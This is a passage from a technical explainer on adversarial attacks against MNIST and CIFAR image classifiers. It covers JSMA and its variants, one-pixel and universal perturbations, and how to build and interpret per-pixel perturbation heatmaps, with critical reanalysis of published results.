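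Few pixels satisfy both conditions on their own, so JSMA looks for pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which satisfies both and gives a saliency of 26.55. In larger groups, more pixels could compensate for each other in this way, but a 28 by 28 image already has 306,936 possible pairs.

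The complete attack works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Add up a and b for every pair of available pixels, and pick the pair with the highest saliency.
3. Set both pixels to white and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the classifier now outputs the target digit, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

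The search is greedy. It never changes a pixel back, so it can miss a smaller set of pixels that would also have worked.

Papernot and colleagues computed the derivatives from the logits instead of the probabilities, because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other digits together lose whatever the target gains, and bᵢ is always −aᵢ. With logits, a pixel can raise the other digits' scores as well as the target's, and the condition on bᵢ rules out such pixels.

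### Results over 270,000 attempts

Papernot and colleagues attacked a convolutional network based on the LeNet design that classified 99.41% of the test images correctly. In a small trial with one image per digit and no limit on the number of changed pixels, JSMA succeeded for all 90 combinations of source and target digits.

They also ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each target digit. The white pixels it added formed a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5, which they took as evidence that the saliency map finds the pixels relevant to each class. However, the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack later changed a black image so that the classifier labelled it as each digit in turn, and a person could recognise none of the digits. That classifier already labelled the unchanged black image as a 1.

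The main test used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. JSMA tried to turn each image into each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attempts in all. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which at two pixels per round allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels. JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of the attempts. The success rates for the three sets were within 0.14 percentage points of each other, so the network was about as vulnerable on images it had trained on as on new ones.

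Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. The average over all attempts was higher, at 4.44%, because a failed attempt changes the maximum number of pixels allowed. These averages are slightly inconsistent, since the overall figure would be about 4.3% if the 2.9% of attempts that failed had each changed 112 pixels. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

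Darkening pixels worked less well, with a success rate of 64.7% over 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink leaves the network with less information to classify the image. A simpler explanation is that most pixels in a digit image are already black, so the attacker has far fewer to darken.

### Hard and easy digits

Papernot and colleagues broke down the 90,000 attempts on test images by source and target. They published the matrix as a grid of shades, and described the pattern as follows:

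| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| As the starting digit | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
| As the target digit | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

With about 1,000 attempts per cell, a success rate of 97% has a margin of error of roughly one point, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. A second matrix, which gives the average number of pixels changed in successful attacks, shows a similar pattern. Attacks in column 1 had the lowest success rates and also required the most changes.

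To find out why, the researchers followed the ten probabilities during the attacks. The hard combinations needed more changes before the classifier stopped predicting the correct digit. After that, all combinations needed a similar number of further changes to reach the target. The researchers connect this with the network's confidence, which is higher for some digits than for others. That could explain the differences between rows, but not why 1 and 7 are hard targets. The columns have nearly the same mix of starting confidences, because the attacks in each one start from images of the other nine digits.

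### Hardness and adversarial distance

The success rate and the average change both depend on the limit of 112 pixels. Papernot and colleagues therefore combined results from several limits into one number, the hardness of a source-target pair:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that rate. In practice, the researcher runs the attack with several limits on the share of pixels it may change, plots ε against τ, connects the points, and calculates the area under the line. Papernot and colleagues used nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, with 9,000 attempts at each.

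Suppose that there are only three limits, and that the attack gives these results for three pairs of digits:

| | Low limit | Middle limit | High limit | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | 20% succeed, 1% changed | 60% succeed, 3% changed | 100% succeed, 5% changed | 2.4 |
| Hard pair | 10% succeed, 1% changed | 50% succeed, 5% changed | 90% succeed, 9% changed | 4.0 |
| Nearly impossible pair | 1% succeed, 2% changed | 5% succeed, 5% changed | 10% succeed, 9% changed | 0.49 |

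For the easy pair, the success rate rises by 0.4 between the first two limits, and the average change is 2, halfway between 1 and 3, so this step contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The next step contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, for a total of 2.4. The hard pair's total is higher, as it should be.

But the nearly impossible pair gets the lowest score of the three. The area covers only the success rates that the attack reaches, so a pair on which it nearly always fails has almost no area. An average distance that leaves out failures has the same flaw. The flaw probably had little effect on the original experiment, because the highest limit allowed 300 white pixels, enough for most attacks to succeed. Anyone who uses the measure with a tight limit or a weak attack should check that every pair reaches about the same final success rate.

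Hardness takes tens of thousands of attacks to compute. As a cheap prediction, Papernot and colleagues propose the adversarial distance, which needs only the saliency map of the unaltered image:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with positive saliency / total number of pixels)

If 196 of the 784 pixels have positive saliency for the target, the distance is 0.75. A value near 1 means the attacker has few useful pixels to start with. In their experiments, the researchers counted pairs of pixels instead of single ones. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances formed a matrix resembling the hardness matrix, but they judged this by eye and reported no correlation. They also suggest using the smallest distance over a large set of images and targets as a measure of a network's robustness. But the count ignores how strongly each pixel affects the scores, so an image with three very powerful pixels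 would look safer than one with a hundred weak ones.

### Whether people can still read the altered digits

If an attacker turns a 1 into something that people also read as an 8, the classifier hasn't made a mistake by labeling it an 8. Papernot and colleagues checked for this by asking 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

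Participants named the correct digit in 95.3% of unaltered images. They were correct about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% of the time when more had changed. The attack's limit was also 14.29%, or 112 of 784 pixels. In a further test that varied how much each pixel changed, changes of up to 0.7 made no noticeable difference to accuracy, while changes of 1 lowered it to about 90%.

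The altered digits mostly remain readable, although participants made about twice as many errors on them as on unaltered digits. The paper also claims that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the study did not test this, because nobody asked participants whether an image looked altered. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes JSMA's changes to about 4% of the pixels as potentially obvious to human eyes.

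The results pool all combinations of digits. People probably find the combinations that need the most white pixels hardest to read, so readability for those may be lower than the overall 90%.

### Later versions of JSMA

In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) found that JSMA gives too much weight to digits with little or no probability. Suppose the classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third digit 0.01 and the rest zero. Only the correct digit is more probable than the target, but JSMA's sum bᵢ gives the other eight digits the same weight as the correct one.

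Their weighted version, WJSMA, multiplies each of the nine derivatives by its digit's current probability before adding them. Another version, TJSMA, also accounts for how much brighter a pixel can get. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so its derivatives count for a tenth of what they would in a black pixel.

Combey and colleagues ran the three attacks on all 9,949 test images that their LeNet-5 network classified correctly, with nine targets each and the original limit of 14.5%:

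| Attack | Success rate | Average number of pixels changed in successes |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 |
| WJSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 |
| TJSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 |

JSMA's success rate of 87.34% is almost ten points below the original 97.10%. Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their network, which they describe as more effective than the original. When they trained a less accurate network, with 98.94% test accuracy instead of 99.49%, JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test images. But the original network had a reported test accuracy of 99.41%, so accuracy alone does not seem to explain the gap. Networks of similar design and accuracy can evidently differ a lot in how well they withstand the same attack.

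Combey and colleagues added 20,000 images attacked with JSMA to the training set. On the network trained with them, JSMA's success rate fell to 77.94% and TJSMA's to 85.08%.

Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, removed the need to choose a target or a direction. Their untargeted version lowers the score of the correct digit. Their maximal version considers every digit and both directions in each round, and takes whichever pair of pixels has the highest saliency. They tested these attacks on all correctly classified test images without a limit on changed pixels, and for the targeted attacks they counted only the easiest of the nine targets. On one undefended MNIST network, every attack in this table succeeded on every image:

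| Attack, using probabilities | Average number of pixels changed |
|---|---|
| Targeted, brightening only | 17.9 |
| Targeted, darkening only | 16.9 |
| Untargeted, brightening only | 18.8 |
| Untargeted, darkening only | 17.8 |
| Maximal, both directions | 14.1 |

These numbers are not comparable with the averages of 32 and 44.6 pixels above, which include hard targets. For the easiest target, darkening needed slightly fewer changes than brightening on this network, although Wiyatno and Xu found the opposite on another of their MNIST networks. If darkening had a success rate of only 64.7% because removing ink removes information the network needs to make an error, it should have needed more changes than brightening even for the easiest target. Its disadvantage seems to come largely from the hard targets and the limit on changed pixels.

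The targeted brightening attack changed an average of 52.0 pixels when it used logits, almost three times as many as when it used probabilities, so the original choice of logits was a poor one for this network. Logits worked better on a defensively distilled network. There, the attack succeeded on all images with logits but on only 0.1% with probabilities, because the softmax hid the gradient.

### Class pairs in the one-pixel attack

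Su and colleagues made similar matrices with a very different attack, which changes one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph to any colour and uses only the classifier's probabilities. The attack relies on differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates over repeated rounds. It starts with 400 random candidates, each a pixel position and a colour. Each round combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

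They attacked three networks on two versions of the test set. The version from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, includes images that someone has rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded. "Any target" is the share of images for which at least one of the nine targeted attacks succeeded:

| Network | Kaggle images, each target | Kaggle images, any target | Original images, each target | Original images, any target |
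|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 19.8% | 68.7% | 3.6% | 22.7% |
| Network in Network | 23.2% | 72.9% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| VGG16 | 17.1% | 63.5% | 6.0% | 30.3% |

The much lower rates on the original images have several possible causes. For those images, Su and colleagues shortened the search to 50 rounds with 300 candidates. They also used only correctly classified images, whereas the Kaggle sample included some that the networks got wrong.

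Some pairs of classes were much more vulnerable than others. The attack often turned cats into dogs but hardly ever into automobiles. The matrices were roughly symmetric, so a class that was easy to leave was usually about as easy to reach. The exceptions differed between networks. On Network in Network, ships were easy to turn into other classes, but other classes were hard to turn into ships. On AllConv, the exception was deer. Su and colleagues suggest that the images of such a class lie close to the boundary of a long, thin region, so a small change easily moves them out, but it is hard to move other images in.

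The evidence for individual cells is thin. On the original test set, each network was tested on 300 images with nine targets per image, or 2,700 attempts. The success rates correspond to 96, 133 and 162 successes, an average of fewer than two per cell. The Kaggle matrices average about 9 to 12 per cell. The cells also contain counts instead of rates, so a class with more images in the random sample gets a darker row. The broad patterns, such as the link between cats and dogs, appear on both test sets and are more believable than any single exception.

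### Digits, model or attack?

JSMA's hard and easy digits do not seem to be simply those that a classifier tends to confuse, so visual similarity may not fully explain the digit matrix. Sikar and colleagues' network misread 8s most often and 0s least often, yet both are hard starting digits for JSMA. The network's most frequent single error was to read a 9 as a 7, yet 7 is one of JSMA's two hardest targets. This evidence is weak because the comparison involves two different networks and only 154 errors.

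Sikar and colleagues also made a matrix from 1.21 million images, most of them with blur, noise, fog or other corruptions. In this matrix, 7s were likely to become 2s, as in the ordinary confusion matrix, but 9s were no longer especially likely to become 7s. The cells hold scores rather than error rates. For each pair of digits, the method finds the one image whose ten output probabilities are closest to a typical output for the wrong digit and converts that distance into a score, so one unusual image can determine a cell.

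The published JSMA matrices come from attacks that could only add ink, which seems a better explanation for much of their pattern. A 1 or a 7 has few strokes, so an attacker can build another digit on top of it, but turning an 8 into a 1 would require removing ink. This fits the results for 1 and 7, which are easy to start from but hard to reach, and for 0 and 8, which show the opposite pattern. It also fits the network that classified a black image as a 1. It fits 9 less well, because 9 is easy both to start from and to reach. The one-pixel attack can brighten or darken a pixel, and its matrices for photographs are nearly symmetric. We would expect this if JSMA's asymmetry came from only adding ink, though photographs and digits differ in many other ways.

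Rebuilding the matrix with darkening attacks would test this directly. If ink is the reason, 1 and 7 should become easier to reach, and 0 and 8 easier to start from. Papernot and colleagues ran 9,000 darkening attacks but reported only the overall success rate and the average share of pixels changed (3.62%), not the results for each pair of source and target digits.

The results also depend on the network. JSMA's success rate differed by about nine percentage points between Combey and colleagues' two networks, and the exceptions in the one-pixel matrices changed from one network to the next. No one appears to have published a replication of the full digit matrix on a second network, since the later JSMA papers compare attacks by their totals. Secondhand accounts of the matrix can also be unreliable. Wiyatno and Xu cite the original paper for the claim that a 1 is hard to turn into anything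 but a 7, which seems to conflict with the matrix, where 1 is an easy starting digit and 7 is a hard target.

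## How is a per-pixel heatmap built from a batch of attacks?

A source-target matrix gives the success rate for each pair of digits but not the pixels involved. To find those, a researcher subtracts each original image from its attacked version, which leaves a perturbation of 784 numbers, one per pixel. A perturbation heatmap combines the perturbations from a batch of, for example, 1,000 images into a single number per pixel, drawn on the 28 by 28 grid. Researchers can combine them in several ways, which can produce very different heatmaps from the same attacks.

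### The basic maps

Write δₙᵢ for the change to pixel i in image n, and N for the number of images. The usual maps are:

| Map | Value at pixel i | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed change | (1/N) Σₙ δₙᵢ | Whether the attack tends to brighten or darken the pixel |
| Mean absolute change | (1/N) Σₙ abs(δₙᵢ) | How much the attack changes the pixel, in either direction |
| Share changed | (1/N) Σₙ 1[abs(δₙᵢ) > τ] | How often the attack changes the pixel |
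| Flip count | Σₙ 1[f(xₙ) = yₙ and f(xₙ with pixel i set to v) ≠ yₙ] | How many images the classifier newly gets wrong when only this pixel changes |

Setting the threshold τ to half a grey level, about 0.002, is enough to keep rounding errors from counting as changes. The flip count does not use the attack's perturbations and requires a separate experiment.

Suppose an attack changes a pixel by +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0 in five images. The mean signed change is 0.06, the mean absolute change is 0.18, and the share of images in which the pixel changed is 60%.

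The 784 values in the share-changed map should add up to the average number of pixels changed per image, which provides a way to check the map. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares several attacks that try to change few pixels. On MNIST, the paper's CornerSearch attack changed 9.21 pixels on average, and JSMA changed 83.92. The average value in a share-changed map would therefore be about 1.2% for CornerSearch and 10.7% for JSMA.

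JSMA's median in the same comparison was only 46 pixels, so a minority of images must have needed far more changes than the rest. These images dominate the map, because one image with 200 changed pixels adds as much to it as 20 images with ten each. To make every image count equally, a researcher can divide each image's perturbation by its total absolute change before averaging.

### Successes, failures and class pairs

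The researcher also has to decide which images to include. A fixed-budget attack leaves a perturbation in every image, including those on which it failed. A minimum-norm attack may return the clean image when it fails, which adds zeros and makes the whole map fainter. For either kind of attack, the map for the whole batch is a weighted average:

map over all attacked images = ASR × map over successes + (1 − ASR) × map over failures

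If the ASR is 80% and a pixel's mean absolute change is 0.2 in successful attacks and 0.1 in failed ones, the combined value is 0.18.

The success and failure maps come from different images, so subtracting the failure map from the success map can show differences between the digits themselves as well as the pixels that make an attack work. If attacks fail more often on digits with thick strokes, the result will partly show stroke thickness.

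For a targeted attack, the map for one class pair averages over the images of digit s that the attacker tried to turn into digit t. For an untargeted attack, it averages over the images of s that the classifier labeled t after the attack. A targeted attack on the whole test set gives about 1,000 images per pair, while an untargeted attack may leave some pairs with only a few.

Heatmaps averaged over few images are noisy. With an L∞ budget, no pixel changes by more than ε, so the standard error of a signed mean is at most about ε/√N. At ε = 0.3, this limit is about 0.01 for 1,000 images and 0.09 for ten. Even with a large batch, we expect about 39 of the 784 pixels to fall outside their 95% intervals by chance. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so these chance deviations can form a cluster that looks like a real effect.

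### How positive and negative changes cancel

The four-pixel classifier from the first worked example shows how much a signed mean can hide. At ε = 0.2, the L∞ attack on a 7 is (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0), which lowers the score. An attack on a 3 has to raise the score, so it is exactly the opposite, (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0). If no pixel reaches 0 or 1, batches of ten images give these maps:

| Batch | Mean signed change | Mean absolute change |
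|---|---|---|
| Ten 7s | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) |
| Seven 7s and three 3s | (−0.08, −0.08, 0.08, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) |
| Five 7s and five 3s | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) |

In the balanced batch, the signed map is blank, so the first pixel, which has the largest weight, looks the same as the fourth, which has no influence.

The same thing happens with ten digits. In *Minimizing Perceived Image Quality Loss Through Adversarial Attack Scoping*, Khabarlak and Koriashkina (2019) trained a single-layer classifier with one weight per pixel for each digit. Subtracting the weights for 4 from those for 9 shows which pixels an attacker should brighten to turn a 4 into a 9. The most important region lies just below the 4, where a 9 has its bottom stroke. An attack from 9 to 4 reverses every sign, so a map that pools both attacks loses much of the pattern.

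Cancellation can also occur within a single image if the attacker has several target digits. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) picks the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images. Changing only those pixels in one image of a 7 was enough to make a small network with 95.72% accuracy classify it as each of the other nine digits. A share-changed map of the nine attacks would highlight the 11 pixels, but in a signed mean, a pixel's increases in some attacks could cancel its decreases in others.

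An attack that only brightens or only darkens pixels avoids the problem. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA each way separately, so the signed and absolute maps of each run would be identical apart from the sign.

Some researchers average perturbations for a different purpose, to remove noise from the picture of a single image. *SmoothGrad* (2017) does this for sensitivity maps, by adding random noise to copies of an image and averaging the maps of the copies. Menn and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, apply the idea to attacks and also average over several networks:

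V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + noiseⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the perturbation computed on network i, m is the number of networks, and n is the number of noisy copies. The averaged perturbations often looked like a negative of the digit, darkening the places where it had ink. Menn and Lee reversed the sign and ran the results through a separate network. For the BIM attack on MNIST, its output matched the original digit 57% of the time, compared with 18% for perturbations without averaging. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, averaging made almost no difference (44% against 46%).

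The method works because the digit stays in the same place in every copy. Across a batch, however, a central pixel has ink in some images and none in others. An attack that darkens ink and brightens blank paper changes that pixel in both directions, so part of the signal cancels along with the noise.

### One classifier, three heatmaps

The norm also shapes the map. In the four-pixel example, the image (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a score of 1.2, which the attacker must bring down to zero. For a linear classifier, *DeepFool* (2015) shows that the smallest L2 perturbation moves the image straight to the nearest boundary. With two classes, this gives

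δ = −(score / sum of squared weights) × w = −(1.2 / 14) × (3, 1, −2, 0) ≈ (−0.26, −0.09, 0.17, 0)

The best attacks in the other two norms look different:

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | Absolute change, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.26, −0.09, 0.17, 0) | 1, 0.33, 0.67, 0 |
| L∞ | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| L0 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

All three perturbations bring the same classifier's score exactly to zero, but a reader who saw their heatmaps without captions could easily think they came from three different classifiers. The L2 map is proportional to the weights, the L∞ map shows only which weights are nonzero, and the L0 map shows only one pixel.

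The L0 map is also partly arbitrary. Raising the third pixel from 0.4 to 1 would bring the score to zero as well. The table lists the first pixel because it needs the smaller change, but both options change only one pixel, so they have the same L0 norm.

An attack's settings can have a similar effect. The algorithm in Khabarlak and Koriashkina's paper skips every pixel whose weights for the original and target digits differ by less than a set threshold. When turning a 7 into a 2, it changed only three pixels with a high threshold and large steps, but made small changes across much of the image with a threshold of zero and smaller steps.

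### Why a one-step L∞ map is nearly flat

FGSM changes each pixel by ε times the sign of its gradient. Before clipping, the size of the change is therefore ε wherever the gradient is not exactly zero, and

mean absolute change at pixel i = ε × share of images with a non-zero gradient at pixel i

If nearly every pixel has some influence, this gives an almost uniform square in which a pixel with a gradient of 5 looks the same as one with a gradient of 0.00001.

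Any pattern that appears in the absolute map after clipping comes mostly from the clipping itself. A pixel with value x can rise by at most 1 − x and fall by at most x. If a pixel is black in every image, the attack can only brighten it. A positive gradient gives a change of ε, and a negative one gives a change of −ε that clipping removes. With pᵢ for the share of images whose gradient is positive at pixel i,

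mean change at an always-black pixel = ε × pᵢ

The signed and absolute means are equal here because no change is negative. If ε = 0.3 and a pixel's gradient is positive in 620 of 1,000 images, both means are 0.186. A neighbouring pixel with a positive gradient in 310 images would be half as bright, even if its gradients were much larger.

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the calculation extends easily to pixels that sometimes have ink. Let k be the share of images in which the pixel is white, and treat it as black in the rest. Let p be the share of the black cases with a positive gradient, and q the share of the white cases with a negative one. Then

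mean signed change = ε × [(1 − k) × p − k × q]

mean absolute change = ε × [(1 − k) × p + k × q]

Suppose the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin, so p and q are both ½. The absolute map is flat at ε/2, but the signed mean is ε × (½ − k). At ε = 0.3, the signed mean is 0.15 for a pixel that is always black, 0.03 for one with ink in 40% of images, and −0.03 for one with ink in 60%. The signed map is a photographic negative of the average digit, even though the attack used no information about the classifier.

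PGD can leave another artefact when it starts from a random point. If a pixel's gradient stays at zero, the pixel keeps its random starting value. For an always-black pixel, clipping sets half of these values to 0 and the other half average ε/2, so the mean change is ε/4, or 0.075 at ε = 0.3. Heatmaps for PGD-trained networks might therefore show a faint background that comes only from the random start, because these networks' threshold filters don't respond when blank pixels rise by up to 0.3. Starting the attack from the original image removes this background.

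### Comparing the map with average ink

Since clipping can print the average digit onto a heatmap, a map of average ink belongs beside it:

average ink at pixel i = (1/N) Σₙ xₙᵢ

The comparison map should be made from the same images as the heatmap, split the same way by class or attack success. If the two maps look alike, or one looks like the negative of the other, the heatmap may show little more than the shapes of the digits.

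One simple way to separate the effects is to run the coin-toss attack on the same images, with the same budget and clipping, and subtract its map from the real attack's map. Another is to map changes to blank and inked pixels separately, dividing each pixel's total by the number of images in which it was blank for the first map, or inked for the second. The researcher should leave a pixel out of a map if very few images contribute to it.

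A single correlation between the heatmap and average ink is less informative, because nearly half of the pixels lie outside the central 20 by 20 square and are almost always blank. If an attack also leaves these pixels unchanged, they can produce a high correlation even when the two maps differ greatly inside the square.

### Colour scale and normalisation

A signed map needs a neutral colour at zero and contrasting colours on either side. An absolute or share-changed map needs only one colour that gets stronger as the value increases. The legend matters because there is no fixed convention. For example, red marks pixels that the attack brightened in Khabarlak and Koriashkina's pictures, but pixels that it darkened in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*.

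Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fit the smallest and largest values in each map. An FGSM map that ranges only from 0.148 to 0.152 then shows as much contrast as one that ranges from 0 to 0.3. Fixed colour limits prevent this and make maps comparable. For an L∞ attack, the natural limits are −ε to ε for the signed map and 0 to ε for the absolute map.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) magnifies perturbations of MNIST digits tenfold because they are hard to see at their real size. The magnified perturbations show that an attack was erasing the bottom right corner of a 2 to make it resemble a 7.

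After reversing the signs on MNIST in the test described above, Menn and Lee also set every value above 0.000005 to 1 and everything else to 0. This was reasonable for testing whether a network could recognise a shape, but a picture made this way would show negligible and large changes in the same colour.

Normalising images before they enter the network can also distort the measured perturbations. Many programs subtract 0.1307 from each pixel and divide by 0.3081, the mean and standard deviation of MNIST's pixels, which makes a perturbation about 3.2 times as large as on the original scale. Black becomes −0.42 and white becomes 2.82, so clipping to the range from 0 to 1 at this point would be wrong. It is safest to convert the finished adversarial image back to the original scale before subtracting the clean image.

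### Changing one pixel at a time

The maps so far show what an attack did, which may include changing many pixels unnecessarily. The flip count instead tests each pixel alone. Trencseni (2019), in *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, did this exhaustively on a convolutional network with 98.9% accuracy. For each of the 784 pixels, his program set only that pixel to white in all 10,000 test images, classified them, and recorded the errors, for a total of 7.84 million classifications.

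Trencseni left out the 110 images that the network already misclassified. Of the other 9,890, only 69 (0.7%) became errors for at least one position of the white pixel. Most positions caused some errors, but in the same few images. In one of them, the network classified a 1 as a 3 when a pixel in the top row turned white.

Trencseni published the number of vulnerable images but no map. His program finds the affected images for each position, so a flip-count map would take only one more line of code. The map would cover at most 69 images. Each image would add one count for every position where it flips, so an image close enough to the decision boundary to flip at 400 positions would count 400 times as much as an image with one vulnerable pixel. A bright pixel in the border might therefore mean only that a few images flip almost regardless of where the white pixel is.

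The choice of white also affects which pixels the sweep finds. In the four-pixel example, turning any one pixel white never gives a "3", though the third pixel reaches the boundary. Turning the first pixel black lowers the score by 2.4 and easily gives a "3". A sweep that tries only white would miss this pixel, even though it has the largest weight. Trencseni suggests that trying other values would show that more images are vulnerable.

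He also contrasts his result with a rate of about 75% for one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. That figure is closer to the rate for the degraded Kaggle images than to the rate for the originals, on which Su and colleagues succeeded far less often. The gap between digits and photographs is still large, but part of it may be due to colour, since their attack could set the pixel to any colour.

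*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents maps of this kind for individual digits. Its tool also sets the pixel's value. It found one vulnerable pixel in an image of a 2 and 47 in an image of a 7. In an image of a 6, changing one pixel could cause the digit to be classified as a 5 or an 8, depending on the pixel's new value. These are single examples, so they do not show that 7s are generally more vulnerable than 2s.

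The tool also tested pairs of pixels, and found some that changed the classifier's answer although neither pixel did alone. The four-pixel classifier behaves the same way. Lowering the second pixel from 0.5 to 0 takes 0.5 off the score, and raising the third from 0.4 to 0.9 takes off 1. Together they take off 1.5 and change the answer, but neither change is enough alone, so a flip-count map leaves both pixels at zero. Testing all pairs on 10,000 images would require about three billion classifications, so larger groups require an attack that searches selectively.

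Vulnerable pixels also tend to have vulnerable neighbours. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) moved successful one-pixel changes to other positions and found that they often worked at one of the eight adjacent pixels but rarely at a random position. The paper attributes this to convolutional layers, whose filters cover several neighbouring pixels at once. A small cluster on a flip-count map may therefore reflect one sensitive filter position, and the exact pixel at its centre may not be significant.

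### One perturbation for the whole batch

A signed mean combines perturbations that the attacker computed separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build it up as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Add v to the next image. If the classifier's answer has changed, go on to another image.
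3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that alters the answer, and add it to v.
4. If v is now over the budget, pull it back within the limit.
5. Continue through the images, in several passes if necessary, until v changes the answer on a large enough share of them.

They call this share the fooling rate. It counts every changed answer, including a wrong answer that becomes right.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, set out the difference between the two kinds of attack in terms of the loss:

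separate perturbations: average over images of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

universal perturbation: max over u of [average over images of L(x + u, y)]

The second value cannot exceed the first, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also choose the same one for all of them.

A universal perturbation is already a 28 by 28 map, but it differs from the signed mean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet photographs, using the sum of the individual perturbations, which has the same pattern as their mean. With both scaled to the same L2 length, the universal perturbation changed 85% of the answers, and the sum changed far fewer. In the four-pixel example with a balanced batch of 7s and 3s, the individual L∞ perturbations sum to zero. A universal perturbation can still lower every score, which turns 7s into 3s and leaves the 3s classified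 as 3s, for a fooling rate of up to 50%.

Digit classifiers are vulnerable to universal perturbations too, but the perturbations have to be fairly large. Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2018), in *PeerNets*, tested a LeNet-5 network on MNIST and set the L2 budget as a fraction of the average image's L2 length:

| Budget, relative to the average image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 92.7% |
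| 0.4 | 33.9% |
| 0.6 | 14.1% |
| 0.8 | 7.9% |
| 1.0 | 8.2% |

The average MNIST image has an L2 length of roughly 9, so a budget of 0.2 corresponds to about 1.8. When Schott and colleagues attacked each image separately, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 8% at a smaller L2 budget of 1.5. The networks differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of an attack's power on digits comes from adapting it to the individual image.

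Using one perturbation per digit recovers much of that power. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as linear by removing its non-linear steps, which leaves one weight per pixel for each digit. The perturbation for a digit raises a pixel by ε where the other digits' average weight is greater than that digit's own, and lowers it by ε where the average is smaller. Computing it requires the network's weights but no images. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the ten perturbations had a fooling rate of 87.49% on MNIST, compared with 97.47% for a similar attack computed separately for each image. The attacker must know an image's correct digit to choose the perturbation.

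Gupta and colleagues also provide a way to avoid sign cancellation. They collected the FGSM perturbations of MNIST test images in a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the patterns that best account for the whole collection. A few patterns accounted for much of the collection, and random mixtures of the first five fooled the network on 36% of other test images. A researcher could draw these patterns as heatmaps. A perturbation and its opposite follow the same pattern with different signs, so they reinforce each other instead of cancelling. In the balanced four-pixel batch, the first pattern is proportional to (−1, −1, 1, 0), while the signed mean is zero at every pixel.

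On an adversarially trained network, the same procedure gave a fooling rate of only 1.7%. The perturbations also had much less in common, so one average map, or even five patterns, would summarise them poorly.

Training can also provide proven protection against universal perturbations. Xu and Singh trained an MNIST network with 99.04% clean accuracy and divided the test images into sets of five. For each set, they calculated a lower bound on accuracy when the same L∞ perturbation of up to 0.3 is added to all five images. The bounds averaged 95.61%. An attacker who must use one perturbation for the whole test set can't lower accuracy more than one who can choose a different perturbation for each set, so no universal perturbation within that limit can bring this network's accuracy below 95.61%.

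### From batch to map

The following pseudocode computes the three perturbation maps and the map of average ink for an L∞ attack. It keeps every perturbation, so the researcher can split the maps by success or class pair without rerunning the attack.

```
signed, absolute, changed, ink = four 28 × 28 grids of zeros
M = 0

for each image x with correct digit y in the fixed list:
    if f(x) ≠ y: skip this image
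    x_adv = clip(attack(f, x, y, ε), 0, 1)
    δ = x_adv − x                    # on the original 0-to-1 scale
    check that no pixel of δ exceeds ε in size
    save δ, y and f(x_adv)

    signed   = signed + δ
    absolute = absolute + |δ|
    changed  = changed + (1 where |δ| > 0.002, otherwise 0)
    ink      = ink + x
    M        = M + 1

divide each grid by M
draw signed from −ε to ε, absolute from 0 to ε,
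     changed and ink from 0 to 1
```

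## What do the heatmaps of digit classifiers show?

Researchers who display perturbations of digits usually show one image at a time and judge the pattern by eye. One image is enough for a linear classifier of two digits, because an L2 attack moves every image of a 3 in the same direction, which the weights determine. Before clipping, the average perturbation therefore has the same pattern as each individual one.

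### Linear classifiers and average digits

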